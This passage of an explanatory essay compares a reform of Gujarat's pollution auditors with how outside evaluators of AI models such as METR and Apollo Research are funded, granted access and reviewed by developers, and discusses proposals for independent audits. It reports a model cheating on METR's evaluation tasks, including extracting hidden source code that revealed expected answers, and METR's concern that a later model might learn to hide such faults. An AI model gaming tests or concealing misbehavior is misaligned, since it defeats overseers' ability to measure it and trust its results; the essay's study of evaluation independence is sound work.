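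There is some evidence on two parts of the reform, tying pay to accuracy and re-checking auditors' work. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been falling each season, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation exactly when accuracy began to affect pay. In the normal system, auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate, perhaps because they had learned that they might be checked. Neither comparison came from the lottery, so both are suggestive at best. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money without becoming more accurate.

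The experiment therefore doesn't prove that auditors lied because the plants were paying them, since a merely lazy auditor would also have become more accurate once somebody was re-checking the work. Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence on dependence from a 2011 study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

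The low price of audits also complicates the first of the four questions, what the supplier knew. Some of these auditors had probably never measured the smoke, so they had no reading to hide. Dependence can keep a supplier from learning the bad news at all, in which case an inquiry will find no memo recording it.

### Who pays for tests of AI models

Companies that build AI models often let outside organizations test them before release. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people. Their terms differ from each other and from those of Gujarat's auditors:

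| | Gujarat's auditors, normal system | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The plant | Donors, while AI companies supply free use of their models | Generally the client, at a market rate |
| Who grants access | The plant | The developer, for unreleased models | The client |
| Who may block a report | No one formally, though some plants filed no report | OpenAI and Anthropic, under terms they set in 2026 | Its published norms do not say |
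| What the company can withdraw | Next year's audit | Access and free use | Fees and access |

METR has gone furthest to avoid depending on AI companies for money. According to METR, its funders include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not take money from AI companies or donations from their employees. The rule about employees seems to have tightened. In an earlier fundraising note, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was open to some of these donations if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

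METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", which are free use of models that companies normally charge for. It has disclosed this, and with $71 million in committed funding it could presumably pay for a good deal of use itself. Access to unreleased models is harder to replace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The three produced without company involvement covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. If OpenAI stopped inviting METR, METR would lose no donations, but it would have to wait for each model's release and would learn much less about what had gone wrong inside the company.

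Developers intend to keep control over when and how deeply outside assessors test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, says that developers may engage these assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". There are good technical reasons to test some things late or only lightly, but the wording lets the developer decide which things.

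Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging clients on the ground that evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on its findings, takes no other grants or investments from companies it tests, and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Evidence from Gujarat supports the argument for fair pay, since auditors there on very low fees often did not do the work. But a flat fee does not remove the fear of losing renewal, because a client can pay Apollo in full for a harsh report and hire another evaluator next time.

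The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so no developer can cut its budget, but it still needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. Gray Swan, a security startup, depends on AI companies in the more usual way, as customers for its services.

### What the companies' terms changed

The clearest documented case of a company's terms affecting a report is METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR opened its report with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval, and added that this was true of no other report on its website. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what was cut after a review by OpenAI, apparently of this report. The cuts included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR sent to OpenAI. Sato says none of the cuts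 affected METR's conclusions or tone.

Extracts from a model's reasoning can help readers judge an evaluator's interpretation, so these cuts are a loss to them. The cuts count as softening only if the missing passages would have made the model look worse, and nothing in Sato's account suggests that they would have. But that account is METR's own, and outsiders cannot compare the versions before and after the cuts.

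By June 2026 the approval requirement was no longer unique. METR (2026) accepted the same kind of agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, in return for access to the model's raw reasoning and to information about incidents inside OpenAI. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports making no changes that it considered problematic, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

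The published findings were not flattering. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The cheating also made it very hard to say how capable the model was. METR normally estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

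| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR published all three numbers and said that none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that wanted to please its client could have published only the most convenient one. It is unclear which one OpenAI would have preferred, since a longer time horizon helps sales but weakens a safety case.

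METR still concluded that the model was not capable enough to automate AI research fully. It based this partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so it was relying on the company it was checking to help answer the most important question. METR also described the visible misbehavior as reassuring, because a company that detects and reports such faults would probably notice worse ones. This argument is reasonable, though a skeptic might call it generous. METR added that it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to hide them.

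Anthropic had even broader control over a METR review published in May 2026. The review assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto publication, but it did neither.

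Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "<50% chance", so even if every respondent had put the chance at 40 percent, their answers would have supported Anthropic's case. Five people at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic messaged them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

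METR objected that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, especially if the company follows up only with those who express concern. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic's staff were not contractors, but they faced the same problem on a smaller scale, because the people with the bad news worked for the company that wanted to rule it out.

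METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion. But it agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a key field of research. METR also wrote a second version of the review, leaving out one significant criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. It published both versions and recommended the original. An evaluator trying to spare its client criticism would more likely have published only the milder version.

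These reports are good evidence that dependence on a company for access does not always silence an evaluator. In 2026, METR also announced that its staff had found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. But outsiders cannot count the reports a company has vetoed, or the criticisms an evaluator never wrote because it expected a veto. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wants companies' review rights limited to redactions in future.

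Both evaluations also reached an overall conclusion that the developer would have welcomed. METR gave reasons for its conclusion, and it may have been right. In Gujarat, the colleges' measurements could be used to tell whether an auditor's report of "within the limit" was honest or merely convenient, but no one re-checks an AI evaluator's conclusions when they depend on confidential material.

### Proposals for independent audits

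Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It aims to stop AI companies from judging their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's role as helping to set standards for auditors. AVERI does not perform audits itself.

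*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". It suggests grading audits by how much assurance they provide, with auditors getting more access at the higher levels. In the interview *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026), Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss auditing whole companies instead of single models. A company-wide audit would cover models the company uses internally and never sells.

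Several of these ideas, and some of the evaluators' existing practices, copy part of the Gujarat reform:

| Proposal or practice | Part of the Gujarat reform it copies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's funding by donors, and the alternatives to "auditee pays" in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Pay from a common pool | The developer can still refuse access |
| Apollo's market-rate fee, whatever the findings | A flat fee that covers the work | The client still chooses and pays |
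| Audits required by insurers or business customers | Random assignment, but only if the insurer or customer picks the auditor | The choice would not be random |
| Traceable audit procedures in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Re-checks | Somebody still has to repeat the tests |

AI evaluators are furthest from copying random assignment and pay for accuracy. A regulator could assign evaluators by lottery from an approved list and pay them from a levy on every large developer. Developers would then lose the power to drop an evaluator, which they keep if the only change is that donations fund the evaluators.

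Gujarat's pollution auditors could already enter the plant and take samples before the reform, so the reform has no counterpart to AVERI's demand for deep access. AI evaluators are still asking for that kind of access.

AVERI also expects market pressure to help where the law does not require audits. According to The Decoder, the idea is that insurers and large business customers could demand them. An insurer would want an honest report because it would have to pay for an accident, but its refusal to insure a developer would matter only if it did enough business with that developer. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, a source of funding that METR rules out. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. This conflict of interest is less direct than an auditor's would be, but AVERI hopes to shape the standards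 that auditors would apply to the donors' employers.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Cost is the weakest of the usual objections, at least for the largest developers. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. AI evaluation costs far more, but the $71 million that METR raised equals about nine hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A small developer would feel the expense more than Anthropic would. Delay may be a more serious problem. METR's review of the Anthropic report took nine weeks from its official start to publication, and by then customers had been using the model for months.

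Companies have better reason to worry about secrecy. An evaluator with deep access may see unreleased models and unfixed security flaws. METR thinks developers can reasonably check reports for sensitive material, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information it receives. But attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer might reasonably object to a lottery that could give its secrets to an organization with weaker defenses. Requiring every auditor on the list to pass a security review would address much of this concern, but it would also shorten the list.

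The list of evaluators to assign would be short, because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign, and independent colleges to re-check them. Many of the people qualified to evaluate these models have worked for the developers or might like to. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by OpenAI next year depends on OpenAI even if a common pool pays their salary. Frequent rotation would also waste scarce expertise, because each new team would have to learn how a company's systems work. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year at a time.

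Copying only part of the reform would require fewer experts. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, with the same access and without warning. This would work best for tests with a definite result, such as how often a model cheats on a fixed set of tasks. It would work less well for a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is "very low", because nobody can measure the right answer soon afterward. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same problem, and might push them toward questions that are easy to score.

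Honest audits also need someone who will act on them. Gujarat's regulator could already shut plants down, and it used that power mainly against the worst polluters. Those were the plants that reduced their pollution. An AI developer that faces no penalty for an unfavorable audit could publish it in full and change nothing.
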